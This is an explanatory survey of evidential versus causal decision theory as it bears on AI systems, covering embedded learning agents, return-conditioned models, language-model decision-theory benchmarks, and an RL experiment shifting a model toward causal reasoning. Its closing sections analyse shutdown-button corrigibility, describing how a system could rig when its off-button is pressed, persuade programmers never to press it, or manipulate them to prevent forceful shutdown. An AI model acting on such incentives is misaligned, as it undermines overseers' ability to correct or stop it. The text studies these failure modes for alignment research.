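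This reply doesn't fully meet the objection. The numbers of agents leaning each way don't have to be equal for their effects to cancel in the agent's expectations. Suppose there are a million distant agents, each with a 1% correlation, and the agent thinks it equally likely that they all lean with it or all lean against it. The expected effect on the stakes is then zero. Raising its credence that they lean with it to 51% adds 1,760 lives to the case for taking one box, and lowering it to 49% adds as much to the case for taking both. The agent's decision would therefore depend on a two-point difference in a guess about minds it has never observed. Someone who thinks a range of credences is reasonable here may get no advice at all. The inductive argument gives some reason to favour similarity, but it is much stronger for known copies than for unknown aliens.

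For a powerful agent, the number of correlated agents matters less than how much they control. Suppose each of the agent's boxes holds a million times as many doses. Its own stakes under each theory grow a millionfold, so the wager would need about a billion correlated agents with ordinary boxes, or 1,025 with boxes as large as its own. Agents with near-total influence over a region are presumably much rarer than people, so an estimate of how many people will ever live is weak evidence about whether the wager works for such an agent.

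If the universe is infinite and every possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often, every agent has infinitely many exact copies. Comparing totals then fails, because infinitely many people receive the cure whatever the copies do. MacAskill and colleagues turn to a principle that compares acts by their expected value within ever larger regions around the agent. As the region grows, the stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay the same, so the principle implies that an agent with any positive credence in EDT, even one in a trillion, should follow it. Many people would take this as evidence against hedging in this way. Another drawback is that moving the same people to different places, without making anyone better or worse off, can change which act is better.

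### Rewriting oneself

If ignoring these correlations leads to worse outcomes, a causal agent that can edit its own program would fix only part of the problem. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at noon and knows that someone will copy it in the evening, after which it will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If the two won't be able to tell which of them is the original, CDT recommends installing a rule of cooperating with copies. The copy will inherit the rule, so the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1.

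Now suppose someone copied the agent in the morning. Nothing the agent does at noon can affect that copy. Whatever the copy is going to do, a rule of cooperating with it leaves the agent with 1 less than a rule of defecting, so CDT recommends the rule of defecting. The copy reasons the same way when it rewrites itself, and the two defect against each other. CDT thus leads the agent to install a program that cooperates with copies made after noon and defects against those made before.

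For predictors, too, it matters when they got their information, not when they use it. If a predictor scanned the agent before the rewrite and consulted the scan a year later, the new program would still ignore the correlation, because the rewrite didn't affect the scan.

The similarity between an agent and distant strangers arose before the agent could edit anything. That similarity would therefore never give a causal agent a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate with them, however powerful it became. Causal theorists would see nothing wrong with this, since they consider the similarity irrelevant. But designers who disagree can't count on a causal agent to start taking it into account later.

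Blackmail gives both causal and evidential agents a reason to change. The blackmailer with the virus, in what Soares and Fallenstein call Counterfactual Blackmail, succeeds against both. Once the virus is there, the agent is no longer uncertain about anything its act could be evidence about, so paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million under both theories. The blackmailer plants the virus only because he predicts that the agent will pay.

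Some authors conclude that an agent should score policies instead of acts, using the credences it had before it saw the virus. A policy of refusing then scores zero and a policy of paying scores −$100 million. If the blackmailer's predictions are wrong with probability e, refusing costs an average of $150 million × e and paying costs $100 million × (1 − e), so refusing is better if e is below 40%. But a refuser who gets the virus by mistake must accept the larger loss. Scoring policies also doesn't settle the dispute between V and U. If the blackmailer has already read the agent's program and made his decision, a policy of refusing is good news but can't influence that decision, so paying still has the higher causal score.

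### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google, describes learning agents that treat their own acts as evidence about other agents without anyone telling them to. An ordinary Bayesian learner has a set of hypotheses about its environment, each of which predicts what it will observe after each act. The team's "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts its acts as well as its observations. If h is everything that has happened so far, the agent's credence that it will observe e after doing a is

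P(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over the universes λ, w is the agent's credence in each universe, and λ(e | h, a) is the probability of e in that universe. The weights depend on a because doing a is evidence for universes in which the agent tends to do a. If other agents in those universes tend to do the same, its act also changes what it expects of them. A causal agent would update its weights on its observations but not on its acts. The two theories therefore differ as V and U do, with universes in place of states.

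If the agent's initial credences about its own program are independent of those about its environment, its acts give it no evidence about other agents, and it behaves like an ordinary learner. The team argues that these credences shouldn't be independent. A learner that favours simple hypotheses should favour universes containing similar agents, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

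The team gives two reasons for having its agents follow EDT. It allows them to cooperate in ways that CDT rules out, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that EDT is correct, since the first assumes that this kind of cooperation is desirable and the second is about engineering convenience. In its discussion, the team also argues more philosophically that an intervention is the right way to model an agent acting on a system from outside, whereas a real agent's decision is part of the universe it is predicting. A causal theorist could accept that the agent is part of the universe and still ask what its decision causes.

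### Equilibria among embedded agents

A player in a Nash equilibrium judges a change to its own policy by assuming the others' policies would stay the same. The team replaces Nash equilibrium with two kinds of embedded equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy has the highest evidential score given that agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about what happens, though they may be wrong about what would follow from acts nobody takes. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the players also agree on how to judge such acts, using a shared probability distribution over the ways their policies might depend on one another. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of either kind, though it is never a Nash equilibrium in the one-round game.

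The convergence theorem applies to games that repeat forever, in which every player sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. Its main condition, called a *grain of truth*, is that each agent's predictions come from a mixture of hypotheses that gives some fixed positive weight to what actually happens, including the agent's own behaviour. Under the theorem's conditions, for any positive margin of error and any probability below 1, the agents will eventually play a subjective embedded equilibrium to within that margin with at least that probability. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

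A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because when an agent adds its own policy to its hypotheses, its predictions change. Its best policy may then change too, and the agent must add that new policy as well. The team shows that suitable sets of hypotheses exist, using either reflective oracles or a related device that the team developed. However, no computer could run the resulting agents, and the team expects practical approximations to violate the grain-of-truth condition.

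Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't promise cooperation. In the team's example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a credence α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the other's policy is an independent draw from a known distribution. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who did the same. After a run of mutual defection, the agent's credence that it faces a copy is

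α / [α + (1 − α) · m]

Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player, so the agent cooperates once its credence that the other player is a copy exceeds one half, which happens when α is greater than m / (1 + m).

Suppose a tenth of the policies never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the remaining defectors drop out in each round. Then m starts at 1 and falls to 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21 after one, two and three rounds. If α is 0.2, the agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on, because three matching moves have made it likely enough that they are copies. If α is 0.05, they defect forever, because m never falls below 0.1 and α would have to exceed about 0.09 for them to cooperate. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria.

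An ordinary learner can also end up cooperating if it gives enough credence to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It then cooperates because it believes its choice causes the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, since the other player is a separate agent choosing at the same time. But no sequence of matching moves would reveal the mistake, so an outsider who saw only the moves couldn't tell whether the players followed EDT or CDT with the wrong causal model.

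### Acts with little or no probability

The embedded agent must give positive credence to every act after every possible history, or some of its evidential scores will be undefined. The team calls this a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to provide it, but the scores of rare acts may then depend heavily on that universe. Suppose that under all its other hypotheses, the agent never opens a certain valve. If it supposes that it opens the valve, it must conclude that it lives in the random universe, and it will judge the act by what happens there. The same problem arises in the example of the $100 bill, where the cosmic ray plays the role of the random universe.

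As the agent learns its own habits, its credence in some acts may converge to zero. The team then scores those acts by taking a limit of nearby models, much as COEDT does. In an embedded equilibrium, the nearby models mix the actual universe with a small amount of the shared distribution that shrinks to zero. Acts that the agent sometimes takes are scored by what actually happens, while acts that it never takes are scored entirely by the shared distribution, however little of it remains in the mixture.

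When agents see only part of their environment and must also learn what rewards their acts bring, the beliefs behind these scores can be almost anything. The team proves that for every environment and every set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For instance, an agent that believes any departure from its routine leads to disaster will never depart from it, so it will never find out that it is wrong. Ordinary learners can make the same mistake, but the team thinks embedded agents may be more prone to it, because they can also treat the departure itself as evidence that they live in a bad universe. An agent that controls a great deal could therefore follow a very poor policy indefinitely, even though all its predictions about what will actually happen come true. More exploration could correct the belief, but it carries the risk that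 Cohen and colleagues identified.

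## Which theory an AI system in effect follows

The team at Google designed its embedded agents to pick the act with the highest evidential score, but few AI systems contain such a rule. Engineers train them on rewards or text, usually without asking whether the systems should follow EDT or CDT. A trained system's choices in a problem like Newcomb's may still match one of the theories. Which one depends on what the system learned from and what it compares when it chooses.

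A program can learn to choose like an evidential agent without having any beliefs about causes. For example, it might play Newcomb's problem many times, record its winnings after each act, and shift towards the act with the higher average. If the predictor foresees every choice, the program averages $1,000,000 when it takes one box and $1,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one.

Now suppose the predictor knows only the program's current probabilities, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the program's probability of taking one box. If that probability is 99%, the program averages $990,000 after taking one box and $991,000 after taking both. It therefore shifts towards taking both, the predictor fills the box less often, and the program ends up with little more than $1,000 a game. The same program looks evidential against the earlier predictor and causal against this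 one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners facing this second kind of predictor, and proves that if a learner of this type settles on a policy, every act it still takes must be a best response to that policy.

### One act or a whole policy

Most systems make a series of choices, and Everitt and colleagues extended the two theories to that case. Their agent has a model of the world that includes a hidden state, which can influence both what the agent does and what happens to it. The model assigns probabilities to the agent's own future acts as well as to events.

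An evidential agent can predict its next observation by treating only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, or by also treating its policy for all later choices as evidence. The two predictions can differ because what the agent would do later, even in a situation that never arises, may be evidence about the current hidden state.

In the example that separates them, half of all agents have a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The parasite lowers an agent's utility by 10, and having a doctor remove it lowers utility by 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Petting the kitten adds 1. An infected agent pets it with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2, so petting is evidence of infection, and both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to do it.

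They disagree about the doctor. The agent that conditions only on its next act reasons that if it stays away, there is a 40% chance that it is infected and meets no kitten. Otherwise it meets a kitten and refuses to pet it, after which its credence in infection is only 1/21. Staying away therefore scores

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

This is worse than the −4 for seeing the doctor, so the agent goes. The agent that conditions on its policy counts its future refusal to pet a kitten as evidence from the start that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that staying away is then worth −3.5, so this agent doesn't go. A causal agent sees the doctor, because half of all agents are infected whatever they would do about kittens. For it, staying away is worth −5, or −4.4 with a 60% chance of a kitten to pet.

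The figure of −3.5 depends on a detail of the formal model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a meaningless second choice, with even odds, and conditioning on the policy excludes half of those histories. Without that choice, staying away would score −5.1 and both evidential agents would see the doctor. If the agent instead conditions on being *disposed* to refuse kittens, the probability of infection is 20%, so staying away scores −2. Conditioning on a policy can thus mean conditioning on a record of acts or on the disposition behind them, and the two can lead to opposite choices.

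Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT, by contrast, is the same whether the agent intervenes on its next act or on its whole policy. An intervention cuts the link between the hidden state and the act, so a causal agent learns nothing about that state from its planned acts. Later acts can't affect earlier observations either. The two interventions therefore give the same prediction for the next observation.

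Their agents also plan only for acts they would carry out. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99% reliable. On the policy version of EDT, looking and then taking one box whatever it sees has an expected value of $990,000, the same as not looking. But like the agent in Skyrms's example, this agent would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. It doesn't look, because it can't rely on itself to take only one box afterward.

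The paper also notes that for any model with several hidden states, one can build another with a single hidden state that gives the same probabilities for acts and observations. Neither evidential agent's scores change. A causal agent using the new model has no separate states to hold fixed, so it makes the same choices as the evidential agent that conditions on its next act. This matters for systems that learn only to predict what comes next. An engineer could program a system to use the causal formula and still get evidential choices, if the system's model doesn't distinguish the hidden causes of its acts from ordinary chance.

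### Which variable the agent sets

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares decision theories using diagrams that make it easier to represent the difference between an act and a disposition. Each variable in these graphs has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision, and another runs from the rule to the predictor's mechanism, which leads to the prediction and then to the money.

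Each theory corresponds to a different operation on the graph. Let D be the decision, R the decision rule, O what the agent has observed, and W its utility.

- EDT uses E(W | D = d, O). The decision is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction.
- CDT uses E(W | do(D = d), O). The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision carries no news about the prediction.
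- Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, uses E(W | do(R = r)). The agent chooses a rule, and the prediction changes with it.

The last formula leaves out O, which makes FDT *updateless*, meaning that the agent picks the rule that looked best before it observed anything. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Under both EDT and CDT, an agent who sees the million should take both boxes, since it can no longer learn or change anything about the contents. If the predictor is 99% reliable, agents who would take both average $11,000, while agents who would take only the second box when it is full average $990,010.

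EDT and CDT also have updateless versions, and FDT has one that does use observations. MacDermott and colleagues list what all six recommend:

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT using observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
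| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the graph lets a change of rule affect the prediction, as if the agent set its rule before the predictor examined it. It still defects against a copy, because physically changing one machine's rule doesn't change the copy's. FDT instead changes the procedure that both machines run.

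Five of the six theories recommend one box in the original problem, so a system's answer to it gives very little evidence of which theory the system follows. Even answers to all three problems can't distinguish updateless EDT from FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

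The theories also require a learner to have different data. An evidential agent can learn its probabilities by watching similar agents choose. A causal agent needs an experiment in which somebody assigns acts at random and the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For FDT, nobody has worked out what experiment would show the effect of changing an algorithm's output everywhere at once. A system trained only on records of other agents therefore has the data for evidential scores, but may lack the data for causal or FDT scores.

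### When an overseer gives the score

Many systems learn from a score that somebody else assigns. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers a system that chooses whichever act it expects an overseer to score highest. The overseer, which could be a person or software, scores the act by how much utility it expects the world to contain. A decision theory can affect both the system's choice of act and the overseer's estimate of what the act was worth.

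Suppose the system faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, and the overseer can see how much money it ends up with. Knowing which act the system took then adds nothing to her estimate, so she gives the same score whether she favours EDT or CDT. The system tries to maximise the money according to its own decision theory.

Now suppose she sees only the act. If she uses EDT, she scores one box at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000. If she uses CDT and thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, she scores them at $500,000 and $501,000. The system knows how she scores, so it takes the act she scores higher.

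| | System follows EDT | System follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the money | One box | Both boxes |
| Overseer sees only the act and uses EDT | One box | One box |
| Overseer sees only the act and uses CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The proof rests on the fact that nobody can expect further evidence to shift their estimate in a particular direction. Let R now be the overseer's score, W the utility she is trying to estimate, and O what she observes. If both she and the system use EDT, then

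E(R | a) = E[ E(W | a, O) | a ] = E(W | a)

The same step works with do(a) in place of a. When the two theories differ, Oesterheld uses the assumption about what the overseer sees to replace one kind of expectation with the other.

The second case is an instance of the earlier bound on V − U. The system's utility depends only on its score, and its act determines that score except for details about which the act provides no evidence. The remaining spread therefore creates no difference between V and U, so it doesn't matter which the system maximises. But the disagreement remains, because someone still has to decide how the overseer should estimate the value of an act.

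After the system has taken one box, an overseer who accepts causal decision theory agrees with an evidentialist that the million is probably there, so the most accurate score is the evidential one. Giving accurate scores will therefore train the system to take one box, which she thinks is irrational, and she can train it to take both only by giving scores she doesn't believe.

If designers want the system to in effect follow the overseer's decision theory, Oesterheld recommends that she assign scores before she sees the consequences. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. An overseer who looks at both the act and its results falls between the two cases, so her theory and the system's need to match. The analysis covers single choices by a system that already knows how the overseer works, so it doesn't settle which theory a system will pick up while it is still learning.

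### Asking a model for a good result

Some systems don't estimate the value of their acts. Engineers label each record of past behaviour with its return, the total reward that followed, and train a model on these records. They then give the model the current situation and a high return, and it produces an act typical of records with that return. Lili Chen and colleagues popularized this method in 2021 with Decision Transformer.

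EDT asks what return to expect given an act. These models reverse the question and ask which act to expect given a return g. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | g) = P(g | a) · P(a) / P(g)

If every act determines its return, the probability P(g | a) of return g given act a is either 1 or 0. A model conditioned on the best return in its records then produces only acts that achieve that return, which is what both EDT and CDT recommend.

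Luck breaks the method. Suppose one act always pays 1, while another is a gamble that pays 5 once in a hundred times and otherwise loses 15. In 200 records, half of each act, the results would be as follows on average:

| | Return of 5 | Return of 1 | Return of −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure act | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble | 1 | 0 | 99 |

The only record with a return of 5 is a gamble, so a model asked for 5 gambles every time, for an average return of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−15) = −14.8. A model asked for 1 takes the sure act. Asking for "at least 1" also works fairly well, since 100 of the 101 records that qualify come from the sure act.

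EDT doesn't cause this failure, because V and U are both −14.8 for the gamble and 1 for the sure act. The residual spread is zero, because the gamble's result is a matter of chance and m(a,s) averages over chance. By the definition used so far, the agent therefore has complete influence over its expected utility. That is enough to make EDT and CDT agree, but for a model that conditions on returns, the returns themselves must vary little once the act is fixed.

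Luck can do more harm when the engineers ask for a rarer return. Suppose luck changes the return in at most a fraction η of all records, and a fraction α of the records have the requested return. Then at most a fraction η/α of the records with that return owe it to luck. If luck changes the return in one record in 10,000 and 1% of records have the requested return, at most 1% of those records are lucky. If only one record in 10,000 has that return, all of them may be lucky. The earlier bound for rare acts had the same form, with P(a) in place of α. In 2022, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a version for sequences of choices, in which the possible shortfall also grows with the square of the number of steps.

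Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba analysed the failure in the same year in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They proposed sorting the records into groups that carry no information about luck and labelling each record with its group's average return. In the example, every gamble would be labelled −14.8, whether it won or lost, and a model asked for the highest label would take the sure act.

### A model that learns from its own output

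A sequence model produces its output piece by piece, using each piece as input for the next. It can therefore mistake its own choices for evidence, as *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, explains.

Suppose a model learns from the records of an engineer who opens a relief valve whenever her gauge shows high pressure, which happens on 30% of days. The records don't include the gauge reading, so the model imitates her by opening the valve on a random 30% of days. But in all its records, an open valve goes with high pressure. Once the model has opened the valve, it predicts high pressure with certainty and acts on that prediction, although the chance is still 30%. Ortega and colleagues called such errors delusions. To prevent them, they propose that the model treat its own outputs as interventions and update its beliefs only on its observations.

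The model uses P(s|a) = 1 when it should use P(s) = 0.3. This mistake doesn't by itself favor CDT, because a careful evidential agent would avoid it too. Such an agent would know that it can't see the gauge, so its opening the valve would tell it nothing about the pressure. The model's error is to treat its own act as if the engineer had done it. But when a model plays against a copy of itself, the link between its act and the copy's is real, and the embedded agents of 2025 depend on sequence models that use their own acts as evidence in this way. Applying the remedy everywhere would therefore remove the cooperation between copies along with the delusions.

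### How language models answer

Language models can discuss decision theory as well as make decisions, so researchers can question them directly. The main set of questions, DTBench, grew out of a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability with questions that have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. The other 130 test attitudes by asking what the model itself would choose or advise.

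*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of attitude and capability questions. One attitude question is whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies, where the first player chooses unobserved. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask into a room where a demon will play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with her.

Misunderstanding no longer explains much of what the best models choose. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing.

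The 2024 study found that more capable models agreed more with EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. It also finds that agreement with EDT rises when a model does more computation before answering.

But a model can give EDT's answers without following EDT. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. EDT and FDT give the same answer to most DTBench questions, so a model that leans towards FDT gets a high EDT score. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, and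 relied on the model's own view.

One of the 12 was Evidential Blackmail. Mythos 5 refused to pay, objecting that paying would only be evidence of a better outcome and would not cause one. It also recognised the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and concluded that refusing was the expected answer. Someone who has read the literature may give the same answer without being disposed to refuse real blackmail.

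*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports similar results from an informal test of the major models of early 2026. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion case. Neither CDT nor EDT in its simplest form recommends both choices. FDT does, but so does EDT combined with the tickle defence, so this test can't show which theory the models in effect follow either.

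Some attitude questions also measure other things. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a user asks an AI assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as agreement with CDT. But the answer may just reflect a view about which details are worth mentioning to a user.

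### How training can change the answers

Training can also shift these attitudes unintentionally. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it by the difference between its grade and the group's average. Suppose 10 of the 16 cooperate. The grades are then

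Cooperate: (9 × 1 + 6 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.2

Defect: (10 × 2 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.33

The group's average is 0.625, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. This continues until every answer defects and gets a grade of 0, although each would get 1 if they all cooperated. Each answer gets its grade with the others held fixed, much as a causal agent compares its acts with the copy's choice held fixed.

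The change also appeared outside the games. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions of DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

A comment on the experiment suggests that even FDT should recommend defection in this setting. The grading gives some support to that view, because training rewards only differences from the group's average. These differences always add up to zero, so a group that cooperates unanimously gets no more reinforcement than one that defects unanimously. An agent that wanted reinforcement would have nothing to gain from cooperating with its copies, whatever decision theory it followed. If so, Kimi's behaviour in the games is poor evidence that it had learned causal reasoning, though its answers to the abstract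 questions still need explaining.

The researchers chose a simple environment in which the effect would be easy to produce, and they have no estimate of its size in ordinary training. Anthropic mentions a similar argument that reinforcement learning may push models towards CDT. Yet its own models learn partly by reinforcement and have moved away from CDT, so either this pressure is weak in practice or something else in their training outweighs it.

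Kimi's new attitude also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never called cooperating with a copy irrational in 20 attempts, and afterwards it did so 18 times. The researchers also asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose members mostly favour cooperation in this case, recommends irrational behaviour there. Kimi never answered yes, before or after training, and its reasoning tended to end in agreement with the forum that cooperation is rational.

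## Where the choice matters in designing a system with wide control

Kimi picked up its new attitude by accident, but designers can also build one theory's reasoning into a system directly when they write the formula it will maximise. If the formula refers to an event, such as someone pressing an off-button, it can use either a plan's expected value given that the event happens or its expected value if something made the event happen. EDT treats acts in the first way and CDT in the second, and the same difference can change how a system treats its off-button.

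### An off-button the system doesn't mind

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. To avoid this, Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) reduces the problem to three steps. The system acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. Let N be the system's utility function for normal work, a function that may contain mistakes, and let S be a utility function that rewards shutting down safely. The system should pursue N if the button is not pressed and S if it is.

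Simply switching from N to S gives the system a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability 30%. The system's expected value is then 7, so it would give up as much as 3 units of normal work to disable the button. If shutting down were worth 20, it would want the button pressed, and might do damage to provoke the programmers into pressing it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents who meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

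The remedy in *Corrigibility* is a correction term, f(a), which the system receives on top of S if the button goes down. For a first act a,

f(a) = E(N | up; a) − E(S | down; a)

The first part compensates the system for the normal work it will miss. The second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. If the button goes down, the system therefore expects

E(S | down; a) + f(a) = E(N | up; a)

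The system expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. The term doesn't depend on the second act, so a system that sees the button go down still does what S recommends and shuts down.

The overall score of a first act is therefore E(N | up; a), and the system chooses as if it were certain that the button will stay up. It can gain by changing when the button is pressed, but not by changing the probability of a press.

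For example, suppose the system's prospects are equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and it can't improve them. By giving up 0.1 of value, it can arrange for the button to go down exactly when they are bad. Under this arrangement, the prospects are certain to be good given that the button stays up. But if something held the button up regardless, they would still be equally likely to be good or bad.

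| | Leave the button alone | Make it go down when prospects are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional score, E(N \| up; a) | 0.5 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Causal score, E(N \| do(up); a) | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

The conditional system gives something up for the arrangement, even though the arrangement improves nothing and shuts the system down half the time. If the good prospect were a one-in-a-million lottery win, the arrangement would still score 0.9, even though it would almost certainly shut the system down.

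Soares and colleagues give a similar example, in which the system builds a small arm to press the button if a coin lands tails. They compare this behaviour to EDT and quote Lewis's charge of managing the news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent it, but leave the details to later work.

To get the causal behaviour, the designers have to change the whole score, and it is easy to make the mistake of changing only the correction term. Suppose they put do(up) and do(down) into that term but let the system maximise its ordinary expected utility, and suppose shutting down is worth 0. With the arrangement, the system gets 0.9 when its prospects are good and a correction of 0.4 when they are bad. The average is 0.65, which is still more than 0.5.

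### Why wider control makes this worse

The arrangement requires the system to learn how things are going before the programmers decide, and to make the button press depend on what it learns. More power makes both easier. Soares and colleagues point out that a system that can't reach the button could still commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that the programmers press it.

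The same incentive applies in reverse to good news. Suppose the programmers find the system's idea of success alarming, and would press the button in 80% of the good cases and none of the bad ones. Cases with good prospects and an unpressed button make up 10% of the total, and cases with bad prospects and an unpressed button make up 50%, so the conditional score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the system could persuade the programmers never to press the button, the score would rise to 0.5. The conditional system would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.33 to change their minds. The causal score is 0.5 either way.

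A bound similar to the one on V − U applies here. Let e be the difference between the system's best and worst prospects under a plan, and suppose the button itself doesn't affect them. Then the plan's conditional and causal scores differ by at most e times the probability that the button is pressed. In the first example this limit is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is exactly how much the arrangement's two scores differ. Because the limit grows with the probability of a press, the conditional score can be most misleading for plans that nearly always end in shutdown.

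Control over the prospects themselves has the opposite effect because it makes e smaller. If good and bad prospects are equally likely, the arrangement is worthwhile when the loss from making it is less than e/2. So the danger is greatest for a system that can easily influence its button and its programmers but depends heavily on luck for everything else.

### What the causal version gets wrong

Fixing the weights on the two utility functions doesn't help if the expectations stay conditional. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, considers a system that gives N a weight of 0.75 and S a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance that the button is pressed. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and an impact has very low utility under N. If the system commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, its expected value for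 N covers only cases where the asteroid misses. The system then acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing the conditional expectations with interventions. In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor imitates the interventions with a three-sided die. A hidden mechanism holds the button up with a very small probability, another pushes it down with the same probability, and otherwise the button works normally. N counts for the system only in the first case, and S only in the second. In both cases, the system cannot affect the button, so it has no reason to press or protect it.

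The system makes bad bets because it ignores nearly everything that will actually happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the programmers will try to press the button. Someone offers the system a bet that pays $1 if they try and the button stays up, and costs a cent otherwise. The system considers only the cases where the mechanism holds the button up. In those cases the bet is worth about 9 cents on average, so the system accepts. But the button almost always works, so the system nearly always loses a cent.

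Taylor's second problem, which she credits to Yudkowsky, is more serious. If the programmers press the button and it doesn't move, they may try to stop the system by force, perhaps with bombs. Suppose the attempt would reduce N from 1 to 0, and the system can, by giving up 0.05, manipulate the programmers into never using force.

| | Do nothing | Manipulate the programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional score | 1 | 0.95 |
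| Causal score | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Given that a working button stays up, the programmers are content and nobody uses force. But if something holds the button up regardless of what they want, there is still a 10% chance that they want to shut the system down. The causal system therefore manipulates them to prevent a use of force that would almost never happen. The conditional version is safer in this example, so designers can't simply adopt the causal formula everywhere. Taylor suspected that a better solution would avoid causal counterfactuals but was unsure whether one exists.

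Neither form of the indifference score gives the system a reason to keep its off-button working. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery. If the machines ignored shutdown commands, E(S | down; a) would fall, but f(a) would rise by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the system wouldn't accept even the smallest loss of N to make the machines obey. A score of E(N | do(up); a) leaves out S, so it has the same fault. Taylor's version can avoid this fault by giving S a substantial fixed weight. With equal weights, the system would give up 0.01 of N to prevent a loss of 5 on S.

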